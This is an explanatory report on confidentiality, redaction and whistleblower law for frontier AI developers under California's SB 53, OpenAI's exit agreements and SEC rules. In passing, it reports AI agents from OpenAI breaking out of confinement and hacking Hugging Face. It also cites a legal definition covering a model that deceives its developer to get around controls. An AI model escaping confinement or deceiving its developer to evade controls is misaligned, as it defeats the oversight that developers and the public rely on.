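# Whistleblower exceptions to confidentiality in frontier AI regulation

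## What may AI developers leave out of the safety documents they publish?

Several governments now require developers of the most advanced AI models to publish documents about the dangers of those models and how the developers handle them. The same laws let developers redact parts of these documents to avoid helping attackers and to protect trade secrets, meaning information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Some employees know what was redacted, but they have usually signed a non-disclosure agreement, a contract to keep their employer's information secret. A whistleblower exception, which lawyers call a "carve-out", lets an insider disclose confidential information to named recipients despite such a contract, a company policy or a secrecy law. Most of these exceptions cover reports to a public authority, but it is much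 less clear when, if ever, they cover telling the public.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first state law of its kind in the United States, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar ones. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year before signing it, he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for one of the bill's last hearings, calls SB 53's approach "very light-touch". Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the state sets no standard for how well they must manage them.

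### What the public gets and what only the state gets

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, each of which had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The safety documents concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

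A large developer must publish two kinds of document. One is a safety framework, which covers the company as a whole. It describes, among other things, the thresholds at which the company would consider a model capable of causing a catastrophe, the precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It largely chooses the framework's contents, but it must then comply with them. If it doesn't, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek.

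The other document is a transparency report, due no later than the release of each new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include some basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments for that model, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the framework. The report can be part of a system card, the long technical description that many companies already publish with each model.

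The word "summaries" allows a company to condense a long assessment into two pages, leaving most of it out without redacting anything, and the company has no duty to list what it omitted. The main check on such omissions is a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements. The ban covers developers' statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with the framework, but it excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

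Two other kinds of information go to the state but not to the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including unreleased ones. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that provision among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns.

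Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Three of its four branches require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, but excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. When AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their confinement and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state considered the event below the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 53 exempts both kinds of filing from public records requests.

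### The redaction clause

A redaction is the removal of a passage from a document that the law requires a developer to publish. SB 53's rules on redactions, in section 22757.12(f) of the Business and Professions Code, apply to both the framework and the transparency report.

A developer may redact a published safety document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another state or federal law. Avoiding embarrassment, a lawsuit or a fall in the share price is not a permitted ground. The permitted grounds are still broad. A company could plausibly describe its test questions, scoring methods and the details of its safeguards as trade secrets, and in a biological-weapons test, much of the same material would also fall under public safety.

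The redaction must also be "necessary" to protect one of those interests. The statute does not define "necessary", but on an ordinary reading the word limits how much a developer may redact as well as why. If redacting one number protects the secret, redacting the whole page is not necessary. A large developer that redacts more than necessary has arguably failed to publish "a compliant document", which carries the same penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer makes the first decision about what is necessary, and the clause does not require anyone to review it.

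Under the second sentence, the developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version. A reader should find something like "we have removed details of a laboratory protocol because they could help an attacker". The duty applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so the developer may be vague where a proper description would reveal the secret.

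The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years. It does not have to send the full text to anyone, and the clause gives no official a right to ask for it, although a court could presumably order the company to produce it in a lawsuit. California's SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and let the Attorney General see the unredacted audit report on request. The developer would have had to keep that report for as long as the model was available, plus five years. Under SB 53, a company can apparently destroy the redacted text after five years even if people are still using the model.

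The European Union also keeps the fuller documents with the regulator. According to a guide to these laws by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send their safety framework and a detailed report on each model to the European AI Office. They publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may also redact the summary of the model report.

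### Who can check a redaction

Readers of the published report see a black bar and a sentence explaining the redaction. A journalist or a rival company's safety team can notice that the explanation seems weak, but they cannot judge whether the redaction was necessary without seeing the redacted passage.

Two reports differ on how much checking SB 53 provides for. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes a bargain in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) found no systematic way to verify compliance and expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI has the stronger case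 on redactions, because the redaction clause does not give any verifier access to the full text.

Outsiders have checked a developer's redactions when the developer allowed it. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) did the same for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, judging the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had access to a version of another Anthropic report with five passages missing from the public version. These reviews are good evidence that an outsider can judge redactions without publishing the secrets. But they depended on Anthropic's consent,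 and companies with something to hide are the least likely to consent.

Anthropic has also redacted an incident from one of its risk reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's model Claude read the redacted passage, rated the incident important and concluded that the company could publish it in some form. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so at the time of the article.

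California may introduce more outside checks on AI developers. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. The law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists California, Connecticut and Virginia as the three states with such a scheme. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that would make independent testing compulsory at every stage from training to release, but the legislature has not enacted them. Illinois goes further and will require large developers to pay for a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to METR. State officials may request access to the unredacted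 audit report, but the auditors will check only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

For now, the employees who wrote the redacted passage, ran the test or read the full report at work are best placed to check the redaction. They can compare the hidden text with the company's stated reason for hiding it and with the promises in the framework. The law determines what they may do with that knowledge.

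### Three bodies of law and two kinds of protection

The most important laws here are from California, the US federal government and the EU. California's SB 53 has whistleblower provisions for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The state also has an older whistleblower law for employees in general. A US federal rule covers trade secrets that insiders disclose in confidence, for instance to a government official. The EU Whistleblower Directive, which member states apply through their own national laws, has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026.

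Whistleblower disclosures are classified by who receives the information. An internal report goes to someone inside the company, such as a manager or compliance officer, and an external report goes to a public authority. Telling a newspaper or posting the withheld passage online is public disclosure, which the law treats very differently from an external report.

They also protect people in different ways. Protection from retaliation is a right not to be dismissed or otherwise punished at work for a report, and an employee who loses a job over a protected report can sue the employer. Immunity is a defence against being sued or prosecuted for the disclosure itself, for example when the company claims that the employee misused its trade secrets. A person can have one without the other. The federal trade-secret rule is an immunity, so an employee who relies on it may defeat the company's lawsuit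 and still be out of work. An employee with a strong claim for unfair dismissal may still face a claim for taking company documents.

### An example: the blacked-out test result

The following example is invented, but its subject is realistic. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to several apparent attempts by individuals to create biological weapons with AI products.

A large frontier developer releases a new model and publishes a transparency report. One section of the report covers a test of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The developer has blacked out a passage in that section, citing public safety in a note beside it. An employee on the test team, who has signed a non-disclosure agreement, has read the full passage.

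**In version A, the company broke its own framework.** Its published framework promised that if a model scored above a certain level on this test, outside biologists would repeat the test before release. The hidden passage shows that the model did score above that level and that the company released it without the second test. This violates SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. The redaction may be a second violation. Public safety could justify hiding the test questions, but it is hard to see why it would require the company to hide that it skipped a step.

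**In Version B, the company followed every rule.** The model scored below the threshold, the company did everything its framework required, and the redaction covers only technical details that could help an attacker. The employee still believes that the released model is catastrophically dangerous. During the trials, the employee watched it guide a novice past a difficulty that normally stops untrained people, and thinks the company set its threshold far too high. SB 53 does not forbid a high threshold. As ARI points out, it also does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use, even if the company itself identified the risk.

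In version A, the employee can compare the framework with the hidden passage and show that they conflict. In version B, the employee has only a professional judgement, which colleagues who saw the same trials might not share.

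## Can a confidentiality agreement stop an AI employee from reporting?

The employee in the example has promised in writing to keep the developer's secrets. US law often prevents a company from using such a promise to block a report to the government, but the employee may not know that, and the contract may give the opposite impression. The best-documented case in the AI industry involves OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

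### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It combined a non-disclosure duty, which is common at technology companies, with a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. A non-disparagement clause can cover opinions and facts that are already public, so it can silence people who don't intend to reveal any secrets. Piper also reported that employees would breach the agreement merely by acknowledging that it existed (quoted in Willison, 2024).

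Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Equity is often the largest part of a technology worker's pay, according to Business Insider. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take it back "egregious and unusual".

Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in spring 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly, and he refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and *OpenAI Exodus*, a commentary on that spring's departures, puts it at 85% of his family's net worth.

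OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post, in which he acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision for doing so and wrote that he had not known about it but should have. Vox then questioned his account and published leaked company papers, including incorporation documents that Altman had signed in April 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that a former OpenAI researcher, Todor Markov, later alleged in a court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor.

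Within a week of the first report, on 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove the non-disparagement language from future exit papers. It released former employees from that language "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) includes an apology from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. By August a spokesperson was saying the release covered all current and former employees, although NDTV reported that Kwon's letter to a group of senators had still mentioned exceptions.

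Press coverage led to this change, and no court ruled on the agreements. Former employees could now criticise OpenAI, but they still had to keep its secrets.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two of Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four then working at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

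The signatories had two complaints about their legal position. Broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. And ordinary whistleblower protections focused on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. One of the signatories, William Saunders, told Business Insider that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements and its dismissal of a colleague, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had led to the letter's demands. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four things:

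- Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested economic benefits.
- They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let current and former employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as the employees protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
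- They would not retaliate against employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The demand about confidential information goes furthest, because it would protect employees who publicly disclose information they had promised to keep secret. But the signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. Until a company had such a process, employees would remain free to go public.

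In version B of the example, where the company has broken no rule, these commitments would let the employee say publicly that the released model is too dangerous. The employee could reveal what happened in the trials only as a last resort, or if the company had no adequate process for hearing the concern. But the commitments were requests to companies, and the signatories could not enforce them.

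### The complaint to the SEC

A few weeks later, insiders turned to an existing law. On 1 July 2024, a lawyer for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the sale of shares and other investments. The letter urged him to act on a formal complaint against OpenAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

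Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four alleged violations. OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. Employees also had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements confidential, and give up the money that the government pays to successful whistleblowers. The consent requirement is probably the most serious, since an employee who obeyed it would have to warn the company before reporting.

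The lawyer Stephen Kohn asked the SEC to fine OpenAI even if it had corrected its contracts, and to require the company to tell all current and former employees that the improper terms were void. OpenAI responded that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. After Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman on 1 August, the company added that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

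That reply did not settle what the contracts had required. Grassley (2024) had asked for the revised agreements and for records of every request employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, including whether OpenAI had agreed. His staff had asked for records twice in July without receiving them.

The SEC declined to comment on whether it had received a complaint, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). The allegations therefore show what insiders believed and documented, but are not official findings.

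### How US law treats a contract that blocks reports

American courts can refuse to enforce a contract term if a strong public policy outweighs the interest in enforcing it. A promise to hide a crime from the police is a standard example. The same reasoning helps an employee who reports a company's lawbreaking to the agency that enforces the relevant law, because the agency needs such reports to do its work and can usually keep the information confidential.

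This protection is uncertain, however. A judge weighs the competing interests only after a dispute has begun, so the employee has to take the risk first. The argument is also weaker when the company has broken no law or when the employee tells a newspaper. In the example, a report to California's Attorney General about the skipped test in version A would probably be easier to defend than a public statement about the lawful but worrying results in version B.

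SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, is much more definite. Under the rule, no one may "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). Enforcing a confidentiality agreement against such a communication, or threatening to, counts as impeding it. The rule has a narrow exception for certain information about a lawyer's representation of a client.

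The SEC can act against a confidentiality agreement without finding that it stopped anyone from reporting. In its first case under the rule, it penalised the engineering company KBR for a form that witnesses signed in internal investigations. The form warned them that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without approval from KBR's legal department. The SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015) identified no instance in which KBR had prevented a report. KBR still agreed to pay $130,000 and added a sentence telling employees that they could report possible violations to federal agencies without its approval.

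Between 2020 and 2024, about 148 departing employees of the shoe retailer Foot Locker signed separation agreements in return for severance pay. The agreements expressly allowed them to file a charge with the SEC and take part in its investigations, but required them to give up any whistleblower award. The SEC considered even this waiver an obstacle to reporting, because Congress had created the awards to encourage reports. *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) states that the SEC knew of no one who had stayed silent because of the clause and of no attempt by Foot Locker to enforce it. The company paid $148,000, or about $1,000 per agreement.

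Penalties of that size would hardly affect a frontier developer, but some have been much larger. The SEC fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million in 2023 over employee agreements with no exception for reports to the SEC, according to Legal Dive. The SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024) describes a larger penalty, though over agreements with clients rather than employees.

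The rule also applies to private companies, which OpenAI was at the time of the complaint. The SEC (2023) brought a case against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, over a waiver of awards similar to the one Foot Locker used, and Monolith paid $225,000. CFO Dive reported that an SEC official told companies the rule covered "both private and public" businesses.

All these companies settled. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) points out that no court has yet decided whether such contract language impedes whistleblowers. A company that went to court might argue that a clause like Foot Locker's, which expressly permits reports, does not impede them. Allen Matkins' *Still More On Whether The SEC Exceeded Its Authority* follows a debate among lawyers over whether Congress gave the SEC the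 power to make the rule. For now, the SEC still enforces it. The Foot Locker order was the first of its kind under the current chair, Paul Atkins, so the OpenAI complaint had not led to a public order under him by that date.

### Why the rule does not cover AI safety as such

Rule 21F-17 protects communications about "a possible securities law violation" because the SEC enforces securities law, which mainly protects investors. A dangerous AI model is not in itself a securities law violation.

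A safety problem can still fall under securities law if the developer misled investors about it. Suppose that in version A the developer told investors it always followed its published safety framework, while its managers knew it had skipped the promised second test. If the statement was important to investors, the employee could report a possible fraud to the SEC, and the company could not use the non-disclosure agreement to stop the report. The report would have to be about misleading investors, even if the employee cared mostly about biological weapons.

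In version B the developer followed its framework, and we assume it told investors the truth. The employee therefore has no securities violation to report, so the rule does not help. It also does not cover contact with other agencies or journalists. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose adding a similar ban to a federal bill on AI whistleblowers.

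### The chilling effect

A clause that no court would enforce can still deter employees from reporting, which lawyers call a chilling effect. An employee who reads that all disclosures need the company's permission may believe it. They would usually need a lawyer to learn otherwise, but may hesitate to show one the agreement if they think even mentioning it is a breach. The company's own lawyers could explain the exception, but asking them might reveal that the employee is planning a report.

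Confidentiality terms can deter even employees who know the law. OpenAI's exit terms let the company threaten to cancel equity without first winning a lawsuit. A former employee certain the threat was unlawful might still have had to sue to recover the money, and few people can comfortably risk most of their family's wealth. Foot Locker's waiver would have affected even employees who understood it, since they would have known that reporting could lose them jobs elsewhere in the industry and earn them nothing.

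It is hard to tell how many people such clauses deter. The SEC found no silenced employee at KBR or Foot Locker, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because a regulator rarely learns of people who decide not to contact it. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign shows that a determined person can resist, but he was probably unusual. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing a majority of its past employees from non-disparagement agreements, which suggests that many others had signed.

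Contracts are only one of the things that discourage insiders from reporting. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, surveyed employees of frontier AI companies and found that none were confident that the government would understand their concerns or act on them. AIWI's *Publications* describes a collection of 22 whistleblowing cases at these companies, 16 of them anonymous. Removing a restrictive clause would not give employees more confidence in the officials who receive their reports, or protect employees from being fired.

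### What OpenAI's own policy allowed

Companies can reduce the confusion by telling employees plainly whom they may contact. OpenAI described its rules in a letter from Kwon to a group of senators on 31 July 2024 (quoted in Warren and Trahan, 2024). Since March of that year, OpenAI had run an "Integrity Line" through which staff could anonymously raise concerns about AI safety or violations of law and company policy. Its employee handbook prohibited retaliation and told employees they could make reports or disclosures to "any national, federal, state, or local government agency".

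On its face, that permission is much wider than Rule 21F-17. It covers every government agency and, as OpenAI described it, is not limited to reports of lawbreaking. An employee in version B could apparently have reported the concern about the model to a public authority without breaking company policy.

The policy met only part of what the "Right to Warn" signatories had requested. When they published their letter, the Integrity Line had existed for about three months, but they still asked for a verifiably anonymous process that also reached regulators and an independent organisation. In its description of the policy, OpenAI did not mention any permission to give confidential information to journalists or the public.

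Warren and Trahan also asked which document would prevail if the handbook allowed a disclosure that an employment or severance agreement prohibited. OpenAI had told the senators that it updated the relevant documents in July 2024, but an employer can generally rewrite a handbook on its own, whereas a signed agreement may bind the employee for years. They asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. Without those figures, outsiders could not judge how well the line worked.

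The EU Whistleblower Directive prevents employers from using contracts to take away the rights it grants, and SB 53 bars agreements and policies that stop covered employees from making the reports it protects (Cleary Gottlieb, *Whistleblowing in Focus*, 2026).

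## Whom may a California employee tell, and about what?

Two overlapping California laws protect employees who report on an AI developer. The older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, applies in every industry, but only when an employee reports a suspected violation of the law. SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2, which apply only to frontier developers. Under these sections, a covered employee may also report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law.

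Both laws cover only people whose employment contract falls under California law, as the Institute for Law & AI notes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A California company's staff in London would have to rely on British law.

### Reporting a violation

Under section 1102.5, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for reporting a suspected violation of a statute or regulation to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation, so an employee who makes a reasonable mistake is still protected. The section also forbids an employer to punish someone it suspects of reporting, or someone who refuses to take part in a violation (text on FindLaw).

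Before SB 53, this law was of little use to people worried about catastrophic risks from AI, because few laws required developers to address those risks. SB 53 created duties to do so, and any employee can now report that a large developer ignored its own safety framework, left required information out of a transparency report, failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident or misled the public about catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI considers this change SB 53's main success for whistleblowers.

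*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers an early accusation that a developer had broken the law, about a model OpenAI had just released. An OpenAI employee with good reason to share the watchdog's suspicion could have reported it to the state at once, and would have been protected even if the suspicion turned out to be wrong.

SB 53 permits only redactions necessary to protect certain interests, so an unnecessary redaction is a violation that any employee can report. In version A of the example, the company skipped the second test that its framework promised and then redacted the evidence. The employee on the test team can report both the skipped test and the redaction, and so can someone in marketing who read the full passage.

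Section 1102.5, the older law, does not apply to an employer's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of "trade secret information". A company could therefore argue that it fired someone for handing over a secret test protocol, not for reporting a violation. SB 53's own whistleblower section has no such exception, so a covered employee who reports the same violation has stronger protection under it. The person in marketing would be safer reporting that the company skipped the test, without attaching the questions or laboratory details. Even then, the company might call the score a trade secret. Trade-secret law separately governs whether the company could also sue over the disclosure.

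### Reporting a danger without a violation

A covered employee may report that a frontier developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. This partly addresses the "Right to Warn" signatories' complaint that whistleblower laws focused on illegal conduct. Senator Wiener called the provision a very bold new step, but the San Francisco Public Press replied that US laws on aviation, cars and railways had protected such safety reports for years.

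It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. On the broader of two readings described by the Institute for Law & AI, everyone who works on information security is covered, because they are responsible for addressing the risk of a critical safety incident, which includes unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to a loss of property. On the narrower reading, only the safety team is covered, or even just its members who work on catastrophic risk. The Institute thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide. Until then, many employees have to guess whether the law protects them before they report.

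The employee in version B does not have this problem. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon clearly counts as assessing the risk of a critical safety incident, since these incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk. A colleague who sells the model to hospitals and only hears about the test is almost certainly not a covered employee, even if the colleague's worry is well-founded.

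The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is large enough to meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. In version B, the employee saw the model help the novice, which is some evidence that it can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Such a weapon could easily kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, as the definition requires. The company would reply that the model scored below its threshold. It might add that the novice could have found the same advice in a textbook, which would matter because SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form.

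The employee only has to show that the belief was reasonable, not win that argument, and notes from the trials would help. The law probably protects this report, but a cautious lawyer would be much more comfortable with version A, where the employee can compare the framework with the hidden passage.

Many serious dangers fall outside the definition. A model that gives bad medical advice might contribute to hundreds of deaths over a year, but the definition requires a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a cyberattack directed by a human does not count, no matter how much the model helps. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity. Luskin (2025) objects in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that lawful government activity can be very dangerous, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

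SB 53 does, however, protect some reports made before harm occurs, although the San Francisco Public Press lists it as giving no such protection. Covered employees may report a danger from a catastrophic risk, and a risk exists before anyone is hurt. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but that definition determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. The text supports Wiener, who told the newspaper that he thought the protection applied "before or after" the harm.

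Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the same newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a problem would cause. The law does not require proof, but her complaint has some merit because an employee who finds a dangerous flaw can rarely tell whether it would hurt 30 people or 60.

### Who may receive the report

Whom an employee may tell depends on whether they are reporting a violation or only a danger. The table shows how the wording of the two laws applies to the most likely recipients.

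| Recipient | Suspected violation, reported by any employee | Catastrophic danger without a violation, reported by a covered employee |
|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Yes | Yes |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes | No |
| Local police or another state agency | Yes | No |
| A federal agency | Yes | Yes |
| A congressional committee holding an inquiry | Probably | Unclear |
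| An individual member of Congress | Unclear | Unclear |
| The employee's manager | Yes | Yes |
| A colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | Yes | Only if the colleague is also a covered employee |

Neither law lists journalists or the public as recipients. Employees may report internally or externally, and they do not have to go to the company first.

The Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports and risk summaries, and so more information about these dangers than any other state office. Oddly, SB 53 does not list it among the recipients for a covered employee's warning. In version A, the employee can still report to it under section 1102.5, because it is a government agency and the company has broken the law. In version B, the employee has to go to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

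SB 53 also requires the Office to let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and employees can use that form too. But an employee who used it to warn of a danger, with no violation and no incident, could not rely on either law for protection.

SB 53 does not define "federal authority". The Institute for Law & AI thinks the phrase is broad but may not cover members of Congress, and Luskin also finds it unclear whether they are included. By contrast, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, expressly protects reports to members of Congress. An employee reporting a violation could instead use section 1102.5, which protects giving information to "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". That wording fits a congressional hearing well, but fits a private meeting with a senator's staff less well.

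The question matters in practice because AI insiders do go to Congress. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI, and three other people who had held high-level positions at OpenAI, Google and Meta testified at a Senate hearing in September 2024. A current employee who described the lawful but worrying trials in version B at such a hearing would be taking a real risk.

Luskin also asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The rest of SB 53 largely settles this, because it requires the Attorney General to send the state legislature a yearly report about covered employees' disclosures, which must mean the state official. Disclosures to the US Attorney General are covered either way, since SB 53 also lists federal authorities as recipients.

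A covered employee can call the state Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. According to *SB 53*, a July 2025 bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Attorney General refers calls to the appropriate authority and must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. The Institute for Law & AI criticises the external channels for having no confidentiality requirement. That seems too harsh on the hotline, though the duty covers only the initial review.

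A more serious weakness is that a protected report may not lead to any action. The Institute points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. The Attorney General can sue the company in version A but has no obvious power to act in version B, even though the law protects the employee who makes the report.

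### Contracts and the anonymous channel

Section 1102.5 forbids a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from making reports. SB 53 adds contracts to that list for covered employees, and forbids frontier developers to sign or enforce such contracts. A developer therefore breaks the law as soon as it signs a non-disclosure agreement that would block a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, or from reporting other violations under section 1102.5. SB 53's ban does not extend to other employees, and section 1102.5 does not mention contracts. Those employees could argue that a standard agreement carries out a company policy, but they would have to persuade a court.

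The San Francisco Public Press notes that SB 53 does not address threats to take back equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements had contained. Still, cancelling a covered employee's shares because of a protected report would look very much like retaliation. Protection for former employees is less certain because the law defines a covered employee, in the present tense, as someone who is responsible for certain risks. The newspaper also reads a clause on falling share values as limiting what a whistleblower can recover in court, but the clause more likely prevents a fall in a company's share price from counting toward the $1 billion of damage in the definition of catastrophic risk.

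Frontier developers must tell covered employees about these rights. They can either post a notice at work and send an equivalent one to remote staff, or give each covered employee a written notice every year and make sure the employee acknowledges it. Many people believe whatever their non-disclosure agreement appears to say, and these notices should help with that. The requirement may also force companies to decide whom they consider covered, which would remove some of the guesswork.

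Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done in response. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

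Covered employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that the company poses a catastrophic danger or has violated SB 53. But they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief, which is a higher standard. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee could use the channel in good faith, on evidence too thin to amount to reasonable cause, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified them and retaliated.

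The company may well be able to work out who sent a report. Only a few people might have seen a particular test result, and the Institute notes that SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company from looking for the person who reported. The law also does not define a "reasonable" channel. A company could put its in-house lawyers in charge of the channel, although their duty is to the company. In version B, the employee might get a faster and better-informed answer from the internal channel than from the Attorney General, but should assume that colleagues will guess who sent the report.

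### What an employee can do about retaliation

A covered employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that the protected report was probably a contributing factor in the company's decision, though not necessarily the main one. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. A few critical performance reviews written after the report would probably not meet this demanding standard. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a similar rule elsewhere in the Labor Code applies to employees who report violations under section 1102.5.

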